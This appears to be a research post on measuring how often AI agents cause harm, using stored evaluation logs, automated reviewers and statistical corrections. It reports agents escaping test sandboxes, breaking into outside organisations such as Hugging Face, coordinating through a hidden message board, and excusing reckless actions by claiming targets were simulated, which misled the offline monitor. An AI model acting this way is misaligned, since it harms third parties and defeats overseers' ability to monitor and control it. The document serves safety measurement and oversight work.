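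Kapoor and colleagues validated the results by reading a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged. This measures Docent's precision but, as with the 118 flagged runs in July, leaves the number of missed cases unknown. Estimating that number would require reading unflagged logs or planting known cases among them.

Missed violations matter more for claims about how often something happens than for claims that it happens at all. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents used the wrong credit card to book flights, and that in eight cases on one benchmark an agent found the answer online instead of working it out. Checking the flags is enough to establish that these things happen. But Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks, and missed violations would make that rate too low.

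Comparisons between models are even riskier. If Docent misses more violations by models that write long, confident explanations, those models will appear to follow instructions better. A precision check could find equally high precision for every model and still miss this bias, because it covers only the violations Docent flagged.

### Three incidents replayed

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that an automated reviewer has the same weaknesses as the agents it reviews. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is reasonable, but the agent wrote much of what the reviewer reads, including its own account of what it was doing.

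Anthropic tested several of its reviewers on transcripts from three of the four incidents. One of them, an offline reviewer, examines transcripts after the event and does not block anything. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like those in the incidents.

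| Reviewer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reviewer, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged, probably only because the model had stated the harm |
| Offline reviewer, without the reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | No figure given | No flags on instructions, tool calls or results |
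| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which convinced the offline reviewer that its actions were permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose about fiftyfold. In the internal model's case, by contrast, the reviewer caught the incident because the model had written about the harm. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have made it clear that any harm had occurred.

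There is no simple rule about whether to show a reviewer the agent's chain of thought. Kirgis and colleagues are right that reviewers need full context, and Ezell and colleagues list reasoning among the most widely useful kinds of evidence. But the reasoning is the account of the agent under investigation, and it may mislead the reviewer. An analyst could run the reviewer with and without the reasoning and have a person read the runs where the results differ. That would have drawn attention to both the Mythos 5 run and the internal model's run, but it would also have produced more false flags elsewhere.

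The main problem in estimating a rate is that the reviewer's sensitivity depends on what the agent writes. For example, two agents might each take 1,000 harmful actions. If the first describes its surroundings as simulated, the reviewer might flag 1% of its actions, or 10. If the second is candid, the reviewer might flag 50%, or 500. An analyst who compared these counts would wrongly conclude that the first agent was fifty times safer. The same error could occur within one company over time, because a new model that justified its actions more persuasively would lower the measured rate without causing less harm.

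A reviewer can flag half of an attacker's actions without recognising the attack. Anthropic also tried its cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers detected hacking, which the exercise required, but did not detect that the target was real. The replay of the offline reviewer doesn't show that it recognised the attack either, because Anthropic gives no flag rate for harmless exercises. Without the model's reasoning, the transcript of an ordinary exercise might look just as alarming as the Mythos 5 transcript.

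The auto-mode classifier, which checks an agent's proposed actions in Claude Code and denies dangerous ones, made the opposite error. It is instructed to allow the intended activities of capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic thinks it denied so few of the internal model's actions because that run looked unusually like a normal exercise.

The estimate also depends on whether an analyst counts flagged actions or flagged runs. The Mythos 5 transcript contains about 1,880 actions, so a 1% flag rate across the whole transcript would produce about 19 flags. An analyst who counted every run with at least one flag would include this run. Anthropic still judged that its offline reviewer would probably have missed the incident.

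Three transcripts are too few to estimate how often the reviewer misses incidents in general, especially since Anthropic chose them because it already knew about the harm. Anthropic also warns that it could not check all the labels from its model-based graders by hand, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. The contrast between 1% and 50% is such a comparison, since both figures come from the same reviewer and the same transcript.

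In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its original reasoning. The log contained evidence that the system was real, but a reader who followed the model's own account from the beginning could easily have discounted it.

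Outsiders have had little chance to measure these error rates. Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August risk report, in which Anthropic describes its offline monitoring. They worked solely from the internal version of that report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They would have needed transcripts with reliable labels to measure how often a reviewer is wrong. Anthropic has separately agreed to give METR access to transcripts for an investigation of the four incidents.

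### The same events under a new label

Even people who read the transcripts closely can change their minds about what the transcripts show. On 30 July, a week after it began its search, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were offline and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It was still analysing the incidents in depth at the end of August, and on 9 September it concluded that they involved two forms of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

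The models' actions had not changed in the meantime. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted what the models wrote about their beliefs, and it later acknowledged that it should have avoided such strong claims on that basis. By September it had also rerun the models from edited transcripts. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, adding evidence that the target was real increased the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted this way because it believed the target was simulated, that share should have fallen. However, Anthropic also found that the model abandoned its original route when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

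That result came from experiments that required access to the model as well as the log. An analyst with thousands of routine transcripts can't run such experiments on each one, and an outside analyst may not be able to run any. Ezell and colleagues met a similar limit when they examined EchoLeak, a security flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

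People disagree partly because they use the label to answer different questions. Anthropic's September assessment still names a configuration error as the immediate cause, so an operational failure and a misaligned model may both have contributed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the same assessment as evidence of a problem with outside suppliers of tests rather than of four separate model failures. The choice of label can also matter politically. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a position it later walked back.

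Among the first three incidents, the number counted as misalignment would have risen from zero in July to three in September, while the number counted as unauthorised entry into outside organisations' systems would have stayed at three. Definitions based on what happened are therefore safer for estimating a rate than definitions based on why the model did it, but accounts of what happened can also change. Anthropic first wrote in its September assessment that the internal model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected this a day later to say that it had tried to enter several and had entered one.

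Reviewers also have to read the logs of all the runs they compare in the same depth. If a company investigates this year's incidents for six weeks but reviewed last year's in an afternoon, it may find more misalignment this year because it looked harder. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, so two teams with equal time might also reach different conclusions.

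### Actions that a log can settle

A table deletion is one of the easier actions to recognise from a log. The command has a fixed form, and the database normally returns a message showing whether it succeeded. A simple text search can find both the command and the message, even if the agent has reasoned that the database is simulated. A person can confirm a match in seconds.

Most deletions in an agent's log are ones that somebody wanted. To identify the unauthorised ones, a shop could give its live database a distinctive name and forbid agents to delete tables there without a recorded approval. An analyst could then use the records to check for a deletion command, a confirmation, the live database's name and a missing approval. The count would include some deletions that the shop reversed from a backup, so it wouldn't measure how much customers suffered.

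Other actions are also clear when the log contains both the action and the rule it breaks. If a customer tells an agent to pay with one card and the agent books the flight with another, both card numbers may be in the transcript. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A reviewer can check these amounts against the airline's policy and the booking record. In such cases, the reviewer only has to do arithmetic or compare two entries, and has little need to guess what the agent believed.

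Confirmation that a deletion took place is as important as the command. If a script hides the deletion from the agent's tool-call log, the shop can find the command in the database's own log, but not when the database belongs to someone else. Anthropic's timeline of the Opus 4.7 incident includes the deletion of a user's account at the real company. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it said only that it had "likely" deleted a real record, though the company's own database would show whether it had.

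## What did developers find when they searched their stored logs?

A reviewer can recognise harmful actions only in the transcripts it is given. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute searched stored records of their tests for agents that had acted against real organisations. Anthropic searched by far the most transcripts, and the incident rate implied by its results changed by a factor of thousands within seven weeks.

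### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own transcripts two days later and found three incidents within a day. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". In six of them, Claude had entered a real organisation's systems without permission. Four of the six were repeats of one exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted them as a single incident. Of the other two runs, one involved Mythos 5 and the other an internal research model.

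This is a good argument for keeping transcripts. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed the evidence for about three months. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed all six.

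The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an agentic search because it wanted to disclose quickly. In such a search, an AI agent decides where to look, instead of a program applying the same test to every file. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident among them, the January run in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task.

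The search never reached the January transcript, so no reviewer had misread it. Planting known cases among the 141,006 runs would have measured how well the reviewer recognised attacks, but it wouldn't have revealed that other transcripts were missing from the search. To find the missing transcripts, Anthropic needed to compare the list of evaluations it had searched with a complete list.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.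 Claude reviewed those in a second scan and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The four incidents served as known test cases, so finding them again is some evidence that the search worked. But a method that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and the people who designed the search already knew what these four looked like. The first scan would also tend to discard a run in which an agent damaged one of Anthropic's own systems without using the internet. That was reasonable for Anthropic's purpose, but it would be a serious gap in a count of all harmful actions.

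The phrase about severity does not rule out milder events. In August, Anthropic had scanned recent internal evaluations for problems with its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which agents run. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic published no count of these, so the 481 million transcripts can't give a rate for anything less serious than a break-in.

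### Which runs belong in the denominator?

Dividing Anthropic's counts by the number of records it searched gives several rates.

| Events counted | Records searched | Naive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |
| 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

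The rate of 1 in 69 million is about 2,900 times lower than the rate of 1 in 23,501, although it is based on one more harmful run. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, not because Claude had become safer between July and September. In most of the added transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to attack an outside organisation.

The lower rate also isn't a rate per run, because it divides seven runs by 481 million transcripts. Those transcripts include logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a job, so a run with five subagents might contribute six transcripts.

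To calculate how often runs with internet access ended in a break-in, we need to know how many runs actually had access, and Anthropic has not given that number. The 141,006 runs were those in which it thought access was possible. The rate would be 1% if 600 of them had access and 1 in 10,000 if 60,000 did, and Anthropic's published figures are compatible with both.

The 9.2 million flagged transcripts would be a poor substitute. A web address can appear in a transcript because the agent read a manual or saw a link in a file, even if it couldn't open the page. Other flagged transcripts may come from tasks in which Anthropic intended the agent to browse the web.

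Network logs would help more, because they should show which runs used the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed theirs more thoroughly. However, an agent that had a connection and never tried it would leave no outgoing traffic. Its run still belongs in the denominator because the agent could have attacked someone, and leaving such runs out would make the rate too high. To count them, Anthropic would need to know how each environment was configured at the time of each run.

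Even defining exposure as having a live connection may be too broad. In three of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after it got stuck. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, the internal research model couldn't reach its target at all, and the early Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. If a live connection is much more dangerous when the agent is stuck, repairing broken exercises would lower the rate of break-ins without any change in the model.

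The four repeats of the Opus 4.7 exercise shared a model, a configuration mistake and a misleadingly named target. They are therefore much better evidence about that exercise than about Claude in general, and an analyst who treated them as four independent events would also calculate too narrow a confidence interval. Even judging the exercise itself requires knowing how often Anthropic ran it with Opus 4.7. Four break-ins would be alarming if there were ten attempts, but if there were 1,000, they would suggest that the model usually stayed within bounds.

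Anthropic's simulations gave far higher rates. In capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This figure measures the model's propensity for harm when an automated auditor is trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't contradict a rate of 1 in 23,501. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

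Anthropic came closer to a usable rate when it searched its training records for a milder behaviour. It looked for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying the website or application was simulated. Researchers sampled episodes from families of similar tasks, had them graded, and weighted the results by the total number of episodes in each family. They found the behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000. It was concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website, where the rate was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late.

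These figures differ for the same reason as the break-in rates, but here readers can see which tasks each figure covers and choose between them. The numerator is less satisfactory because the websites really were simulated, so nobody was harmed. The figures estimate how often Mythos 5 made a certain excuse in training, which may or may not predict how often it would cause damage elsewhere.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

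OpenAI started from a breach and reconstructed what had led to it, whereas Anthropic had searched a large number of transcripts for incidents. OpenAI published its findings in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. The agents responsible for the breach were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal server that many runs shared.

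| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on Artifactory, which grew into a message board | No alert recorded in the timeline |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | An alert about network scanning; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
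| 4–5 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Another alert; staff found an unauthorised user and took the server offline |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, after an alert the day before |

The records contained good evidence of trouble before the breach, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it. On 27 June, they traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

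An event can therefore be in the logs, and even in an employee's notes, without being included in any count of incidents. The estimated rate for a given month also depends on how the analyst dates each event. The successful escapes to the internet began in May, but if they were dated by when OpenAI understood them, they would cluster in July and August. That would look on a chart like a sudden deterioration, when it was partly a result of people finally looking.

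OpenAI's own logs recorded the agents' side of the attack, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's logs to confirm the target as quickly as it did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

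An investigation of this kind can explain a breach in detail, but it is a poor basis for estimating a rate because investigators choose records for their connection to the breach. Outsiders also can't assume that a company publishes every incident it finds. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

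### One incident or 700 agents?

METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The breach can thus count as one incident, as 700 agents, or as the 41 Hugging Face servers on which OpenAI says its agents ran code. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between companies. Anthropic's four incidents outnumber this single breach, but its seven harmful runs are a hundredth of the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

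The count of 700 agents shows the scale, but the agents did not decide independently. The count therefore reflects how fast a discovery spread as well as how the model tends to behave. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for others to use. Agents in separate runs later reproduced a technique for reading files from Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had shut the board down on 9 July, far fewer agents might have joined in, even if each was just as willing to attack.

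Of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that had already used the forbidden board, 700 (58%) attacked someone. This percentage doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents will attack when given the chance, because it leaves out any agents that took the same test and never used the board.

A count of actions depends heavily on what the software treats as one action. On the compromised servers, the agents installed a script that fetched new instructions every five seconds. An analyst could count the installation as one action or count every fetch, which would come to 17,280 per server per day. The transcripts may also be too unreliable for such a count, since noze reports that 7% of those METR examined were spoofed rather than genuine. Anthropic's incidents raise the same counting problem on a smaller scale. In a single run, its internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's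 application.

The count of one incident depends on how events are grouped. OpenAI's report also describes the escape to the internet in May, the takeover of Artifactory in June, an attempt in July to plant a malicious file in OpenAI's own test system, and a separate attack on 19 July that gave agents control of a group of OpenAI's servers. The total could reasonably be five incidents, or one if they are all treated as a single continuing failure of containment.

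The right unit to count depends on what the rate is for. To estimate how often agents begin an attack, it is probably best to count separate episodes and treat agents that copied one another as part of the same episode. Estimating how much outsiders suffer requires counting the organisations affected and recording what happened to them. The denominator has to match the unit counted. Dividing 700 agents by the number of evaluations would be meaningless if one evaluation can launch hundreds of agents.

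### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest denominator of the three. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

That is 8.2% of runs, or about 16 actions per 100 runs. The share of runs is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,501, even though both sets of tests included Mythos 5. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in internet access. AISI deliberately provided access, so it didn't have to work out afterwards which runs were connected, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs include an unknown number that were properly sealed off from the internet.

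The definitions also differ, because Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into somebody's systems, while AISI counted attempts. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes those attempts as unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, harmless. AISI's 122 runs might therefore contain no incidents by Anthropic's standard. To match AISI's standard, Anthropic would have to add any run in which Claude scanned or probed a real organisation and failed to get in, and the published results don't include the number of such runs.

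The overall rate of 8.2% may not match any single model's rate. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the 122 runs covered seven models, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining five models took none, and Mythos 5 accounts for eight or nine of the 10 runs with such actions. If AISI divided its runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in about half of its runs. Testing Mythos 5 more often would have raised the overall rate even if no model behaved differently.

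The number of challenges is also unclear. AISI's summary describes one challenge run 122 times, but the technical report, as Willison quotes it, refers to 122 attempts on two challenges. If there were two and all 19 actions came from one of them, the rate was higher than 8.2% for that challenge and zero for the other.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. Nobody had discovered the agents' actions by reading transcripts, and the number of runs and actions came from the investigation that followed. Network monitoring might have missed an agent that transferred less data. One of the agents submitted code to a software project, whose human maintainer rejected it, and a submission like that needn't involve much data.

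The alarm also determined which runs AISI investigated. An evaluation that has just set off an alarm is likely to have more unsanctioned actions than one that hasn't, so 8.2% isn't a reliable estimate for AISI's other tests. To estimate a rate for all its testing, AISI would need to do the same investigation on evaluations in which nothing seemed wrong.

The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 actions as one incident. This suits a catalogue of news stories, but counting entries would give AISI's 10 runs the same weight as one mistake by one agent.

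### What outside investigators could add

METR also scanned its own evaluations, and reported in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that this initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised more detail later. The result can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs, the share with internet access and the method of the scan. Anthropic's first review would also have reported no incidents for January.

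METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents could be more informative. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases that Anthropic missed as well as re-examine those it found. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as of customer data.

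On 5 November, METR published a report about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. To estimate a rate, METR would probably benefit most from Anthropic providing a table of every cybersecurity evaluation, with the number of runs per model and whether each run had a live connection. METR could then divide the seven known runs by the number of runs in which the same thing could have happened.

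## How is a rate calculated from rare events and imperfect labels?

An analyst who knows the number of runs still needs the number of events, and usually has only an automated reviewer's flags to estimate it from. As in the July example, most of those flags can be false even when the reviewer is very accurate.

### One million runs

Suppose the coding agent's vendor has transcripts of 1,000,000 runs. In 100 of them, the agent deleted a table without permission, though nobody at the company knows this yet. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 80 of the 100 true events and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 runs, or about 1,080 in total. Dividing flags by runs gives a rate of 10.8 per 10,000, about 11 times the true rate of 1 per 10,000.

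Almost all of this error comes from false flags. If the reviewer's sensitivity fell to 40%, it would raise 1,040 flags instead of 1,080, a difference too small to notice on a chart. If its specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, it would raise about 2,080, and the company might think its agent had become twice as dangerous.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. The company uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts, then estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of its positive labels are false. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until the model has relabelled the same sample and experts have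 checked the posts that contributed most to the rise.

When events are common and the reviewer misses many of them, the raw rate can instead be far too low. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in *Catching One in Five*. The agent's automated quality check caught roughly a fifth of the recurring problems that people found in the transcripts. They calculate that if such a check reported problems in 10% of conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. They present this as an illustration because they had not measured the check's specificity.

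### Correcting the flagged share

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978. The flagged share, a, consists of the true events that the reviewer catches plus its false flags:

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of runs with the event, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

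p = (a + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, a is 0.00108, so p is 0.00008 ÷ 0.799, or about 0.0001, which is the correct rate of 100 events in a million runs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires a reviewer that does better than random guessing, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

The estimate was correct because the analyst used the correct error rates. In practice, analysts have to estimate those rates, and when harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can make the result very inaccurate.

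| Specificity the analyst assumes | Estimated events in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 725 |
| 99.9% (the true value) | 100 |
| 99.8% | −1,153 |

If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.95%, the estimate is about seven times the true number. With 99.8%, the analyst expects about 2,000 false flags, more than the reviewer raised in total, so the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. This convention is reasonable, but readers could mistake the zero for evidence that nothing happened.

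Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of work. Suppose people read 10,000 event-free runs and find that the reviewer wrongly flagged 10 of them. The measured specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The estimated number of events is negative at the lower end of that interval and about 670 at the upper end.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that shows where the uncertainty comes from:

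variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the reviewer has labelled a million runs (n), and people have checked its labels on 10,000 event-free runs (m₀) and 100 true events (m₁). The estimate is then 100 events, give or take 780. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the reviewer's specificity, the share of event-free runs it correctly leaves unflagged. Even an analyst who knew both error rates exactly would get 100, give or take 80, because the number of false flags varies by chance between sets of a million runs.

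The correction works much better when the outcome is common. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of only 70%, and varied the true rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. With 1,000 machine labels and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An analyst could therefore use the correction to estimate the share of runs in which an agent asks a question, but it would be nearly useless for a rare event such as an unauthorised deletion without a very large set of labelled runs.

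### Comparing two agents

The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected rate, since the variance grows with 1/J². Reporting J is good practice, but a high J doesn't guarantee a usable corrected rate when events are rare. The reviewer in the million-run example has a J of 0.799, higher than any judge in Fiedler's main case study, and the corrected rate is still unusable with 10,000 event-free checks.

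Fiedler's warning about comparisons is more serious for agent logs. Human labels are expensive, so an analyst may measure a reviewer's error rates on one agent and reuse them for another. Suppose two agents each delete 100 tables in a million runs, but the second writes in a more alarming style, so the reviewer's specificity on its transcripts is 99.88% instead of 99.9%. The reviewer then raises about 1,280 flags for the second agent. If the analyst corrects that number using the first agent's error rates, the estimate for the second agent is 350 deleted tables.

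Fiedler found a real case of this when testing two models on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and reusing the error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In his simulations, a large enough difference in J between two models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. In Anthropic's replays, removing the model's reasoning from the Mythos 5 run changed the flag rate about fiftyfold, which suggests that agents' transcripts can differ even more.

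One alternative is to track the rate that a fixed reviewer reports, without trying to estimate the true rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used model graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates. They state that their figures come from fixed procedures that may be imperfect.

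Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates and the rates measured later had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is useful for spotting changes, but it doesn't show that either rate is close to the truth, because the same grader can make the same mistakes twice. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the measure of success. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the rate measured later was 35.2. If a grader wrongly flagged one reply in every 100,000, those errors would account for more than half of a measured rate of 1.7.

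### Reading the runs that nobody flagged

An analyst can avoid the problem with specificity by having people check every flag. In the example, staff read the 1,080 flagged runs and confirm 80 events. At five minutes per transcript, this takes 90 hours. The analyst then knows that at least 80 deletions occurred, without assuming anything about the reviewer's error rates.

The 998,920 runs without a flag may also contain events. In two-stage sampling, the reviewer first sorts all the runs, and people then read a random sample of those it did not flag. Suppose they read 5,000 and find no events. At 95% confidence, the rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which would mean about 600 missed events. The total is therefore between 80 and 680.

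This result provides little information for more than 400 hours of reading. With 20 missed events among nearly a million runs, a sample of 5,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Finding none does rule out a much larger failure, such as a reviewer that missed 2,000 deletions.

To show that the reviewer missed no more than 20 events, staff would need to read about 150,000 unflagged runs without finding an event. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than six years. The check would probably fail, because the reviewer did miss 20 events and a sample of that size would contain about three of them. Finding three would give the analyst a fair estimate of the number missed, but with a wide interval, from about 4 to 58.

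### Reading more where events are likely

Staff can find more of the missed events with stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups, called strata, and samples some groups at a higher rate than others. They then give each run they read a weight equal to the number of runs it represents.

Suppose the reviewer gives every run a suspicion score, and 20,000 unflagged runs scored just below the threshold. These contain 18 of the 20 missed events. Staff read 4,000 of them, giving each a weight of 5, and 1,000 of the other 978,920 unflagged runs, giving each a weight of about 979. If they find four events among the 4,000 and none among the 1,000, the estimate is 4 × 5, or 20 missed events. If they had read 5,000 runs drawn at random from all unflagged runs, they would probably have found none.

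Stratification gives a weaker guarantee about the other runs, however. Finding no events in 1,000 of them still allows for about 2,900 events, compared with 600 for all the unflagged runs under the even sample. If staff found one event, it would add 979 to the estimate. Stratification therefore gives a better estimate when the score is informative, but is poor at ruling out a kind of event that the score doesn't detect.

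Removing runs that could not contain the event is safer. If the vendor can establish that 900,000 of the unflagged runs had no way to reach a live database, only 98,920 unflagged runs remain, and reading about 15,000 of them without finding an event would limit the missed events to 20. But the access records have to be right. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but they did have one.

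Pinterest samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. Dobi and colleagues report that violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone. Pinterest uses the score only to choose which posts the model labels, not as a label. Every post keeps some chance of selection because weighting can't account for a group of posts that nobody samples.

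Very uneven weights can cancel out the benefit. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 5,000 readings above have an effective sample size of about 1,040, so for estimating anything unrelated to the suspicion score, they are only as precise as about 1,040 evenly sampled readings. In Pinterest's simulations, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but extreme use produced an interval nearly three times as wide as the moderate one.

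Anthropic also used a weighted sample, stratified by families of similar tasks, to estimate that Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was simulated in about 0.025% of training episodes. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 episodes from all of training would contain two or three cases on average. A sample of 10,000 early episodes from the computer and website tasks where the behaviour was concentrated would contain about 65. If the behaviour occurred nowhere else, the early and late rates in those tasks imply that they made up between 4% and 18% of training.

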